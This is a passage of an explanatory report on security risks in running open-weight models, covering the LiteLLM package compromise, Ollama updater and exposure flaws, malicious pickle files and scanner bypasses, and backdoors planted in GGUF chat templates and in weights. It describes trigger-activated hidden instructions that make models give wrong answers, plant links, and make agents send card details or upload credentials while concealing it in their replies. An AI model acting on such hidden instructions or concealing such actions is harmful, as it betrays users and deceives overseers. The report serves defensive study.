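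Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes what the code did next. In version 1.82.7, the code ran when an application used LiteLLM's proxy, which forwards requests. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nobody opened LiteLLM. It collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a server with a name resembling LiteLLM's. It then installed a background program that repeatedly contacted a second server, downloaded whatever file the attackers had put there and ran it.

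The background program was a control channel through which the attackers could send new commands for as long as it stayed in place. Depending on the program's permissions, a command could in principle have copied prompts, shut down a runtime or swapped the model's files. Datadog Security Labs describes credential theft and attempts to spread to other machines, but no tampering with models. It warns that going back to a clean version of LiteLLM is not enough, because the background program remains and the attackers still have the stolen credentials.

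The sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) relays Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to removal, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI hosted the packages, so its figures probably deserve more weight. Both counts are of downloads rather than victims, and automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

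Many people installed the malicious versions because they had not told their software which version to use. PyPI says LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute. The 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions averaged roughly 780 a minute, from which PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations took whichever version was newest. Hnyk also looked at 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted a malicious version.

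The attack did not affect operators who had fixed the version in advance, such as users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which specifies the exact version of each package. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records a checksum for each package (a short code computed from its contents) so that the installer rejects an altered copy. It also recommends a "cooldown", which makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both compromised versions of LiteLLM. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises operators to let those through separately.

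### Ollama's automatic updates

With vLLM, the operator normally decides when to update. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Windows and macOS, so the company behind it can send new code to many computers without asking each owner. This gives the company more potential influence than OpenAI has over a copy of gpt-oss on someone's laptop.

Ollama's Windows updater did not check that updates came from the company, which is the least an update system should do. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, reported that the function for checking updates approved every file it received. A second flaw let whoever supplied an update choose where on the disk it was saved, including the folder of programs that Windows starts at login. In its FAQ, Ollama tells users to click "Restart to update", but CERT Polska found that the Windows version could install updates silently.

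To exploit the flaws, an attacker first had to control the reply to Ollama's request for an update. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* describes three ways to do so: breaking into Ollama's update servers, changing settings on the victim's computer, or intercepting its network traffic with a forged certificate. None of these is easy, and neither Help Net Security nor CERT Polska mentions a real attack.

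CERT Polska confirmed the flaws in versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5. Bartłomiej Dmitruk, who discovered them, told Help Net Security that his company had found the same code in every release up to 0.22.0. The company had written to Ollama in late January and received one acknowledgement but no further reply. Hartmann (2026) reports in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* that Ollama's developers added a fix to the main code on 11 May but had not yet released it when he wrote.

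Dmitruk advised users to turn off automatic downloads in Ollama's settings until a fix arrived. This also stops Ollama itself from sending updates automatically, but the user then has to install later security fixes by hand. Checking signatures would have blocked only updates from impostors, so a user who accepts automatic updates would still have to trust the company that signs them.

### Ollama servers open to the internet

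A runtime usually works as a server, even on a laptop. It waits for requests from other programs, such as a chat app, and sends back the model's answers. By default, Ollama listens at 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same computer can reach.

Many people want to use the model from a phone or share it with colleagues, and Ollama's FAQ explains how to do this by changing the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting. Setting it to 0.0.0.0 makes Ollama accept connections through every network the computer is on. If the computer has a public internet address and no firewall blocks the connection, anyone on the internet can then send it requests without a password. vLLM can require an access key, but only if the operator sets one.

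Two security organisations, SentinelLABS and Censys, measured how often this happens by scanning the internet for Ollama servers over 293 days. *Silent Brothers*, which SentinelLABS published in January 2026, reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries.

The number of servers open at any one time was much smaller. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while about 13% of all hosts, or some 23,000, appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76% of the observations. Home internet connections often change address, so the total may count some machines more than once. But the scan covered only Ollama, so it missed open servers running other software.

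A stranger who finds an open server can use the model at the owner's expense. SentinelLABS expects criminals to want such servers for writing spam and phishing messages, since no company is watching for abuse. The stranger can also interfere with the owner's use. Ollama's FAQ gives a one-line request that removes a model from memory, and the server accepts it from anyone who can connect. By default, Ollama rejects new requests once 512 are waiting, so a stranger who sends enough of them could lock the owner out.

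The researchers could also read the system prompts of some servers, and at least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. Hartmann describes a separate flaw, fixed in version 0.17.1, that let someone without a password obtain parts of Ollama's memory.

SentinelLABS considers models that can act on other systems the greatest danger. More than 48% of the hosts advertised "tool calling", the ability to request actions such as running code or searching files. This figure probably overstates the danger, because a model only writes the request and a separate program has to carry it out. The scan could not show how many of these hosts had connected their model to anything valuable.

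Attackers look for these servers. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) relays findings from GreyNoise, a company that set up decoy AI servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Analysts thought most of this activity was reconnaissance, in which attackers map possible targets for later. The findings show that an open server is likely to attract attackers, but not how often they do damage.

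An operator who downloads gpt-oss becomes responsible for the access control that OpenAI handles on its own servers. Much of this is simple, such as keeping Ollama's default address or putting a firewall or a password-protected gateway in front of the server. But a hobbyist who changes one setting to reach a model from another room may not know that it needs doing.

If the operator fails, OpenAI cannot step in. A cloud company could switch off a rented machine, but SentinelLABS points out that home networks often have no equivalent. The owner can also be hard to find. The researchers could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method, so anyone who discovers one of these servers has no obvious person to warn.

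## Pickle files that run code when a model is loaded

Some pickle files contain a hidden program that runs when the operator loads the model. The program connects to a stranger's server and waits for commands. Unlike an attack on an exposed Ollama server, this works even if outsiders can't reach the machine, because the machine itself opens the connection. A firewall that only blocks incoming connections therefore doesn't stop it.

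Most model files that run code when loaded use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A few other formats can also run code, but *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

### How a pickle file runs a program

A Python program holds a model in memory as a collection of linked objects, such as layers, arrays and settings. Pickle saves these objects as a series of instructions for rebuilding them. To load the file, Python follows the instructions in order, keeping intermediate results on a pile called a stack. Most instructions are harmless, such as those that put a number on the stack or gather several numbers into a list.

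The danger comes from instructions that import and call functions. An import instruction names a function, which Python fetches from the software installed on the machine. A call instruction then runs it on inputs that the file supplies. Ordinary models need these instructions too. For example, a file may call a function from PyTorch, the most common library for training models, to rebuild an array of weights.

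Besides functions that build models, a pickle file can name Python functions that delete files, open network connections and pass commands to the operating system. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file can't define a new function, only refer to existing ones. An attacker gets around this by storing a program as text in the file and calling a built-in function that runs text as code.

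Code in a pickle file runs with the permissions of whoever loads the file, before the model produces any output. The file's remaining instructions can then rebuild the model correctly, so the user may notice nothing. Python's documentation warns users never to load pickle data from a source they don't trust.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* focuses on one of them, `goober2`, which a new user called baller423 had uploaded. Loading the model opened a "reverse shell", meaning that the victim's computer connected to a server and gave whoever ran that server a command line on the victim's machine.

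The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network. After the model disappeared, JFrog found the same code in other models, one of which carried a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog concluded that researchers might have written the code, but objected that they had published a working attack that connected to a real address. To see what the attackers would do with a victim, JFrog set up a decoy machine with fake passwords and connected it to their server. The connection ended after a day without anyone sending a command.

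A year later another security company, ReversingLabs, found two more models with reverse shells, which Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimates from screenshots that they had been online for more than eight months. They probably affected few people, because PyTorch's usual loading function can't open the format they were compressed in. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new method.

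Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites another JFrog count, of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million, or fewer than one in 2,500. Even that may overstate how many came from criminals, because JFrog says that most of the "malicious" code it sees comes from researchers and bounty hunters, and their code may only open the calculator on a Mac. Some users reported one of the reverse-shell models as dangerous, but none of these accounts describes stolen data or a damaged system.

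The danger to an individual victim is still serious, because a reverse shell gives someone else control of the whole computer, like the background program in the LiteLLM attack. That control goes to whoever altered the file, who need not be the model's developer. If a stranger added a reverse shell to a copy of Llama, for example, Meta would gain nothing from it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an outsider can slip code into a model: publishing an altered copy under another name, hijacking a trusted account, or tampering with the files on their way to the user.

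To receive data from the program or send it new commands, the attacker also needs a network connection to the victim's machine. On an isolated computer, or behind a firewall that blocks outgoing traffic to unknown addresses, the program still runs and can delete or change files, but it can do only what the attacker wrote in advance.

### What scanners look for and how attackers get past them

Hugging Face scans every pickle file that users upload. One of its scanners, the open-source PickleScan, reads the file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they import with a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face displays the imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. It warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof", and JFrog noted in 2024 that users could still download a file marked unsafe.

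To catch every attack, PickleScan would need a complete list of dangerous functions and would have to read each file exactly as PyTorch does. In 2025, Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* described four flaws showing that it did neither. One let a file install a malicious package from the internet by calling a function missing from the list. The other three involved the ZIP archive in which PyTorch stores a model. An attacker could give a pickle file inside the archive an unexpected name, or make the archive's internal records inconsistent. PickleScan then overlooked the file or crashed, while PyTorch still loaded it. PickleScan's maintainer fixed all four flaws by version 0.0.23.

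JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more flaws in PickleScan. JFrog reported them in June 2025, and the maintainer fixed them that September in version 0.0.31. A misleading file extension made PickleScan use the wrong method and stop with an error. A wrong checksum in the archive also stopped PickleScan but not PyTorch, which didn't verify checksums. PickleScan also labelled an import "suspicious" instead of "dangerous" if it came from deeper inside a package on the list of dangerous imports. JFrog advises organisations to reject any model whose scan fails, which would have stopped the two attacks that relied on errors.

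The models that ReversingLabs found revealed a similar weakness in PickleScan, which checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, so a program near the beginning of a file runs before Python reports a fault near the end. Hugging Face has since changed PickleScan to handle broken files.

More such mismatches are likely, because pickle has no official specification. In *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) explain that Python includes three separate programs for reading the format. Two load files, and the third, which PickleScan relies on, only lists the instructions in them. They ran randomly generated pickle files through all three programs and found 14 differences, four of which could get a malicious file past a scanner. When they published in May 2026, Python's maintainers had released six fixes.

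Scanners also raise many false alarms. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran PickleScan on 697 harmless files, and it flagged 177. They also inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in a sample from popular repositories, and every one was harmless. Most were image-recognition models that made legitimate use of a common Python function that attackers also use. Users who see many such warnings may start to ignore them.

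Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that examines how a file uses each function. It simulates loading the file without running anything dangerous, then uses a language model to judge whether the steps make sense for rebuilding a model. In their tests, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. But the researchers already knew how these attacks worked, so the results are weaker evidence of how well DITTO would detect a file written specifically to mislead the language model.

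PyTorch's loader is stricter. Since version 2.6, it has by default blocked any function that isn't on a short approved list, so it doesn't have to detect attacks. But it also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that the restricted loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load. The researchers' loader, PickleBall, analyses a library's code to determine which functions its models need. In their tests, it loaded 79.8% of the harmless models and blocked all the malicious ones.

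### Code in the model's repository

A downloaded model can also come with code that isn't in a pickle file. Many Python programs load models with Hugging Face's Transformers library. If the library doesn't yet have the code for a new architecture, the developer can put that code in the model's repository. The library will download and run it if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model hubs, and give DeepSeek's R1 as an example. The custom code has the same access to the machine as a program hidden in a pickle file. It is ordinary Python text, so a programmer can read it before running it, but few users are likely to do so for every model.

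The option is off by default, so no such code should run without the user's consent. In 2026 researchers disclosed several flaws that let code run anyway. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes how a single entry in a model's `config.json` could run an attacker's code even with the option off. The flaw affected machines that had the `kernels` package and Transformers 4.56.0, released in August 2025, or any later version before 5.3.0, released in March 2026. Avoiding pickle would not have helped, because the configuration is separate from the weights.

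OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records another flaw that overrode the setting, this time in Transformers' code for loading the LightGlue model. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* describes one in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models. In one variant, Diffusers checked the files in one repository and then ran code from another.

A less serious problem was still open on 1 September 2026, when the US vulnerability centre CERT/CC published *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent*. Some versions of Transformers saved a repository's code on the user's disk before asking permission to run it. If the user refused, the code did not run but stayed on the disk, and CERT/CC warned that the library might use it later when loading a model the user did trust.

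### The chat-template flaw in llama-cpp-python

A GGUF file contains no pickle instructions, but it can contain a chat template written in Jinja2. Jinja2 has a "sandbox" mode that stops a template from reaching the more dangerous parts of Python. llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, did not use this mode.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected and rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10. A malicious template could run any command on the computer when someone loaded the model or started a chat. According to SC Media's *6k plus AI models may be affected by critical RCE vulnerability*, an attacker could have downloaded someone else's model, added a malicious template and republished the file. The weights would be unchanged, so the model would answer as well as before.

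Checkmarx's *Llama Drama* counts more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that could have been affected. These were GGUF models with templates, not models known to be malicious. In May 2024 the package's developers released version 0.2.72, which runs templates in the sandbox. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, a sandboxed template causes an error if it attempts something unsafe.

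This was a mistake in one runtime, and operators could fix it with an update. Pickle is harder to fix because the format is designed to call functions. Even with the sandbox, a template can still change the text that the model receives, since templates are meant to do that.

### Safetensors and the pickle files that remain

Safetensors prevents this kind of attack because its files hold no instructions. The loader never looks up functions named in a file, so an attacker would need to find a bug in the loader itself. Kellas and colleagues note that the format is widely considered secure after independent security audits.

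The protection applies only if the program loads the safetensors file. Many repositories keep a pickle copy next to it for older software. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Those repositories had a total of 2.1 billion monthly downloads, although many of these may have been of safetensors files.

Pickle is much less common among newer models. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier study's 44.9%, because that study also included old repositories, many of which are still online. Large companies still publish in the format. The most popular new pickle model came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

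An operator who needs one of these models can first convert it to safetensors. Hugging Face's *text-generation-inference documentation* says that since version 2.0 its server converts pickle files automatically only if the operator sets the `trust-remote-code` option. The documentation recommends an online tool that makes a safetensors copy and submits it as a proposed addition to the model's repository. The operator can use the copy without opening the pickle file, even if the model's author never accepts the addition.

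## Chat templates in GGUF files that add hidden instructions

Even a sandboxed template can change what the model receives, and Fogel and colleagues used this to build a backdoor, hidden behaviour that someone plants on purpose. It stayed inactive until a chosen phrase, the trigger, appeared in a conversation. They changed only the template in a GGUF file, not the weights. An attacker could spread such a file by republishing someone else's model, as with the llama-cpp-python flaw.

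### How an altered template works

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on an open-weight model. Its application sends the system prompt and the user's message to the runtime, which applies the template and passes the result to the model. If the application filters incoming messages, it does so before the template runs. A filter on the answers checks only what the model writes, so neither filter checks the text the template produces.

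Developers train models to give instructions in the system prompt more weight than user messages. A template can add text to the system prompt, and nothing in the model's input distinguishes that text from what the operator wrote.

Fogel and colleagues define the attack in symbols. Let *T* be the original template and *m* a conversation, so that *T*(*m*) is the text the model receives. Let *τ* be the trigger, *π* the hidden instruction and *mᵤ* the user's latest message. The altered template *T′* works as follows:

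*T′*(*m*) = *π* followed by *T*(*m*), if *mᵤ* contains *τ*

*T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise

The altered template returns the normal text unless the trigger appears in the latest message. If it does, the template puts the hidden instruction at the front, ahead of the operator's system prompt. The match is not case-sensitive.

Without the trigger, the two templates produce identical text, so an operator who tests the model with ordinary questions won't notice a difference. The attacker doesn't have to be connected when the trigger appears, because the victim types it. A good trigger is a phrase that the intended victims are already likely to use. One template can hold several triggers, each with its own instruction.

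The change is also small. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines, while the template for Google's Gemma has about 250, according to NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf*.

### Wrong answers and planted links

Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and gpt-oss. The models ranged from about 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

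| Model | Accuracy with the original template and no trigger | Accuracy with the altered template and the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

In the other two conditions (the trigger phrase with the original template, and the altered template without the phrase), accuracy differed from normal by an average of only 1.7 percentage points.

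Some of the wrong answers would be hard to spot. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the altered template answered medicine instead of the priesthood. Other errors were cruder, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the researchers, and the trigger was "include references if relevant". On average, the models included the link 90% of the time when it had to be visible, 81% when it had to be hidden in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display, and 67% when it had to be encoded. The paper's summary figure of more than 80% fits the visible and hidden links but not the encoded ones. No model produced the link without the trigger.

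The researchers repeated both tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, another runtime for servers. The results differed little, because all four runtimes apply the template before the model runs.

However, Ollama sometimes replaces a file's template. According to the documentation for *ggufdoctor*, a free program that checks templates, Ollama compares the template in an imported GGUF file with a list of 37 known templates. If fewer than 100 single-character changes separate the file's template from one on the list, Ollama uses its own version instead. This could remove a very short hidden instruction by accident, but Ollama matched only one of the ten real templates that ggufdoctor's developer uses for testing.

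*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the same weakness independently and got less consistent results. The hidden instruction was to give a fixed answer when sorting text into categories. With a single word as the trigger, Llama 3.1 70B gave the attacker's answer almost every time when sorting film reviews into positive and negative. When sorting Amazon product reviews into six categories, it gave the attacker's answer 36% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

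Both groups found that models which follow instructions well are also easier to subvert. Among the Llama models that Fogel and colleagues tested, accuracy under attack fell steadily as size increased, from 19.2% for the smallest to 0.2% for the largest. They warn that this is a correlation and that they haven't shown its cause. But the pattern makes sense, since the attack relies on the model following instructions, and it suggests that better models won't solve the problem.

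### Agents that act on a hidden instruction

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because other programs carry out the actions it requests. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 episodes (attempts at a task) on two standard tests for agents. In AgentDojo, which simulates work such as banking and booking travel, the hidden instruction gave the agent a second goal. In Agent Security Bench, which offers the agent an extra tool belonging to the attacker, the instruction was to use that tool. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

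| Model | AgentDojo, with the trigger | Agent Security Bench, original template | Agent Security Bench, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

Without the trigger, the rate on AgentDojo never rose above 0.8%. Qwen3-8B did better than the others, but not by detecting attacks. It writes out its reasoning before it acts, and when attacks on it failed in AgentDojo, about 46% of the time it had kept to the user's task. In another 28% of those cases, it reached its length limit before acting.

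The researchers also tried the defences that come with these tests, most of which mark off text from outside sources so that the model won't treat it as instructions. These made little difference, because the hidden instruction arrives as part of the system prompt. Only one defence had a large effect on Mistral 8B. It cut the attack's success rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

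Two demonstrations used real agent software. In one, the researchers altered the template of a Qwen model and had it buy goods from a mock shop. The template added its hidden instructions when "Card Number" and "CVV" appeared in the latest message, which happened when the agent reached the checkout page. In all four trials, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In the other, a programmer asked a coding agent to make a web application "production ready". The agent did so, but also added a line that loaded a script from the researchers' server. When someone opened the finished application, the script sent that person's login credentials to the researchers.

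On a computer with no network connection, an altered template gives the attacker only the influence built into the template. If the model can use a browser or write software that others will run, the hidden instruction can also open a control channel. For example, if the instruction makes the model write an application that loads a script from the attacker's server, the attacker can change that script at any time, and every copy of the application that loads it will run the new version.

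Fogel and his co-author Omer Hofman extended this in a talk listed by OWASP (2026), a software-security organisation. They showed an altered template that instructed a coding agent to install a package the attacker controlled. The attacker would then have much the same power as the people behind the LiteLLM attack.

### Why Hugging Face's scans passed the altered files

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, whose scans raised no warning. The researchers then removed the models. The scans look for known malware, unsafe pickle instructions and similar dangers, but the lines added to the templates were ordinary template code. Some commercial scanners check templates for a different problem. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101*, for example, describes a warning about templates that would run code on the operator's machine.

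Even a user who checked the template on Hugging Face could have read the wrong one. Fogel (2025) explains in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that a repository often holds several GGUF files of the same model in different sizes, and that Hugging Face's page displayed only the first file's template. An attacker could put a clean file first and alter the templates in the others.

Fogel's company, Pillar Security, reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that this concerned how its site displayed templates and was not a vulnerability, and that it would consider the point in future designs. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

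Hugging Face has too many GGUF files to check by hand. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct chat templates among the site's 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantised models on the site.

### Searches for altered templates in circulation

Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes how Splunk, which makes software for analysing large amounts of data, searched for real attacks. In January 2026 Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models from more than 2,500 accounts. Hodgkinson wrote a program that downloaded only the first 20 MB or so of a file, enough to read the template without the weights. He loaded the results into Splunk's software, removed duplicates and was left with roughly 50 templates worth reading.

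He mainly checked whether the template inside a file matched the one the repository showed to users. Where they differed, he found harmless explanations, such as a change of style or an adjustment for a different runtime. He concluded that the attack was "a plausible but currently unexploited risk".

This is reassuring, but 50 is far below the 3,130 templates that Fogel and colleagues counted three months later. Growth can't explain the gap, since Pillar had already counted around 2,600 in January. More likely, Hodgkinson's figure covers only the templates that remained after he grouped similar ones. Such grouping could hide a backdoor of a few lines.

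A larger search had a similar result. The developer of *c4nary*, a free scanner, used it to check 137,698 templates from Hugging Face, and it gave serious warnings for 28 repositories. In 24, the template tried to run code. The other four contained hidden instructions that depended on what the user wrote, and all four appeared to be tests or research. One of these, `test-qwen2.5-7B`, instructed the model to insert a link and not say why.

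The scanner can miss a hidden instruction in unusual wording. It also checked only a representative file in each repository, so an attacker who altered just some of the files might have escaped detection. Neither search covered companies' private collections or files that attackers send directly to a victim.

So far, the evidence for the attack comes from laboratories and demonstrations, and nobody has reported a criminal using it. Pillar sells a product that detects altered templates, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) also treats the number of altered templates in circulation as an open question.

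### Comparing a template with the original

The simplest way for an operator to check for this attack is to extract the template from the GGUF file and compare it with the one in the original developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that does this. It computes a checksum for each template and, if the checksums differ, displays the added or removed lines. A hidden instruction would appear as an unexpected block.

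If the two templates match, the operator knows that nobody has tampered with this part of the file. If they differ, somebody has to work out why, because many changes are innocent. The volunteers who convert models to GGUF often also repair the template. One replacement, the *buun Qwen3.6 chat template*, lists 25 fixes to the official version. Companies also add their own system prompts or safety rules.

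Added instructions are not suspicious in themselves. The official template for Qwen 2.5 includes a default system prompt that tells the model its name and maker, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* points out.

On 3 September 2026, ggufdoctor's developer measured how often the chat templates in popular GGUF files differ from the originals. The survey covered the 400 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, with no more than two from any publisher, and ran a fixed set of conversations through each file's template and the original. Only 185 could be compared. In 26 of those, or 14.1%, the model would have received different text from what the original template produces. Most of the differences affected tool calling. One of the 26 came from Qwen itself.

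The other 215 repositories show how hard it can be to find an original at all:

| Why no comparison was possible | Repositories |
|---|---|
| The publisher didn't name an original model | 71 |
| The original was no longer on Hugging Face | 59 |
| The original was available only to approved users | 23 |
| The original had no template | 21 |
| The model was not a chat model | 41 |

The survey's method is better at finding accidental faults than backdoors. An altered template behaves normally until the trigger appears, so a fixed set of conversations would reveal it only if one of them contained the trigger. Comparing the text of the templates would reveal the extra lines, but it would also flag every cosmetic change. Fogel and colleagues think this would cause too many false alarms for large-scale use.

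They suggest that hubs instead look for templates that both check the user's message for a particular phrase and then add a system instruction. But an attacker who expects hubs to look for this can disguise the phrase. Using a language model to judge templates doesn't reliably help, since Wang and colleagues found that one caught only a small fraction of their altered templates.

A digital signature would avoid some of this guesswork. If Qwen signed its templates, a runtime could verify that a template came from Qwen and that nobody had changed it since. According to OWASP, Fogel and Hofman have proposed making templates a separate, signable item in CycloneDX, a standard for listing software components. A volunteer who repaired a template would have to sign the new version, and the operator would have to decide whether to trust the volunteer.

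An operator who can find the developer's original template can use it without first determining whether the one in the GGUF file is malicious. llama.cpp can load a template from a separate file and ignore the one inside the GGUF. Some people already do this to fix bugs, using files such as *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, which also works with vLLM and LM Studio. Using the developer's template would remove the hidden instruction, but not a trigger trained into the weights.

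### Safety rules in the template

The template's position also makes it useful for defence. Fogel and colleagues wrote a template that removes any markers a user has typed to imitate the system prompt, then labels the user's text as untrusted. They tested it on seven models with 100 harmless questions and 100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

On average, the models refused 61% of the jailbreaks with their normal setup, 69% with the new template, and 73% when the researchers also added a safety-focused system prompt. They refused almost none of the harmless questions. But the template alone did not help the Mistral model, and Llama 3.1 70B refused more jailbreaks with only the system prompt than with both the prompt and the template.

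Hidden instructions in a chat template can help an operator who runs a public chatbot, because visitors can't edit the template. They also protect a user who downloads the model and leaves the template unchanged. But the developer can't force an operator to keep the instructions, because they are text in a file on the operator's own computer. The operator can delete them or load a different template without retraining the model.

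## Hidden triggers trained into model weights

Someone can put a backdoor in a model's weights by training it to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. That training changes the same numbers that the model uses for everything else, so an operator can't find the backdoor by reading the weights and then delete it, as they could with a hidden instruction in a chat template.

Microsoft distinguishes poisoned weights from malware such as programs hidden in pickle files, which scanners can look for. The runtime does the same multiplications for a model with poisoned weights as for any other, and only the results differ.

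Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define such a model in symbols. Let *x* be the input, *y* the output and *T* the trigger. The probability that the model gives a particular output is then

*p*(*y*|*x*) = *pₜ*(*y*|*x*), if *x* contains *T*

*p*(*y*|*x*) = *p_b*(*y*|*x*), otherwise

where *p_b* is the model's normal behaviour and *pₜ* is the behaviour that the attacker wants.

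### How a model learns a trigger

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built programming agents with a backdoor of this kind. They took about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes tasks by issuing commands and made two versions of each. In one, the system prompt gave a year before 2026 and the assistant did only what the user had asked. In the other, the year was 2026 and the assistant also issued a command to upload the user's credentials to an outside address.

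The researchers then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on both versions. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the text in its examples. The prompts in the two versions differed only in the year, so training changed the weights to make the upload command likely when the year was 2026 and very unlikely otherwise.

In tests on 1,000 new requests, the agents issued the upload command at least 99.6% of the time when the year was 2026, and at most 0.6% of the time otherwise. Their replies to the user never mentioned the upload. The original Qwen models, given a conversation that already contained the upload, mentioned it in more than 90% of their replies. The researchers had not rewarded concealment, but they had copied the replies in their training examples from the harmless conversations, so none mentioned an upload.

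In 161 training runs, no attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, and success was common with about 1,000 or more. If the poisoned conversations outnumbered the normal ones, the agent often issued the upload command in other years too, which would make the backdoor easier to catch.

### How a trigger reaches a model with no network connection

A computer system has an *air gap* when it has no network connection to the outside. An air gap does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the operator copies the backdoor onto the system along with the model. After that, the trigger only has to appear in the model's input.

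Some triggers appear without any action by the attacker. A model has no clock, but a date trigger works even on an isolated machine if the application writes the current date into the system prompt, as many do. The experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used the user's city, a range of network addresses and the language of the request as triggers. Pallakonda and colleagues cite earlier work in which the trigger was news from after the model's training data ended, so the backdoor would stay inactive until certain events had happened.

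An attacker who wants to choose when a backdoor activates can make an unusual phrase its trigger and get that phrase into the model's input later. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes agents with backdoors that respond both to the user's words and to text the agents read while working. So an attacker could put the phrase on a web page or in an email that the agent will read. If the machine is isolated, someone has to bring the phrase in, for example by copying a report that contains it onto the machine.

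Like other built-in influence, a backdoor gives the attacker much less power than a control channel. After delivery, the attacker can't observe the backdoor or change it, even to cancel a trigger set for a certain date. If a backdoor made the model obey any instruction that followed a certain phrase, the attacker would still have to get each new instruction into the input.

The air gap also limits what the backdoor can do. The upload command in the SilentCall experiment would fail on an isolated machine because it could not reach the outside address. A backdoor that made the model write insecure code or give wrong answers would still work, so an air gap doesn't remove the risk that the supplier of a closed model might sabotage it, which a later section covers.

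Like an altered template, a backdoor can open a control channel on a connected machine. *Model-as-a-Trojan* describes an agent that, once triggered, gathers stored information about the user and sends it out disguised as ordinary search requests. If the agent also acted on the replies, the owner of the server that receives the requests could steer it from then on.

### Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment

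The best-known experiment on backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model.

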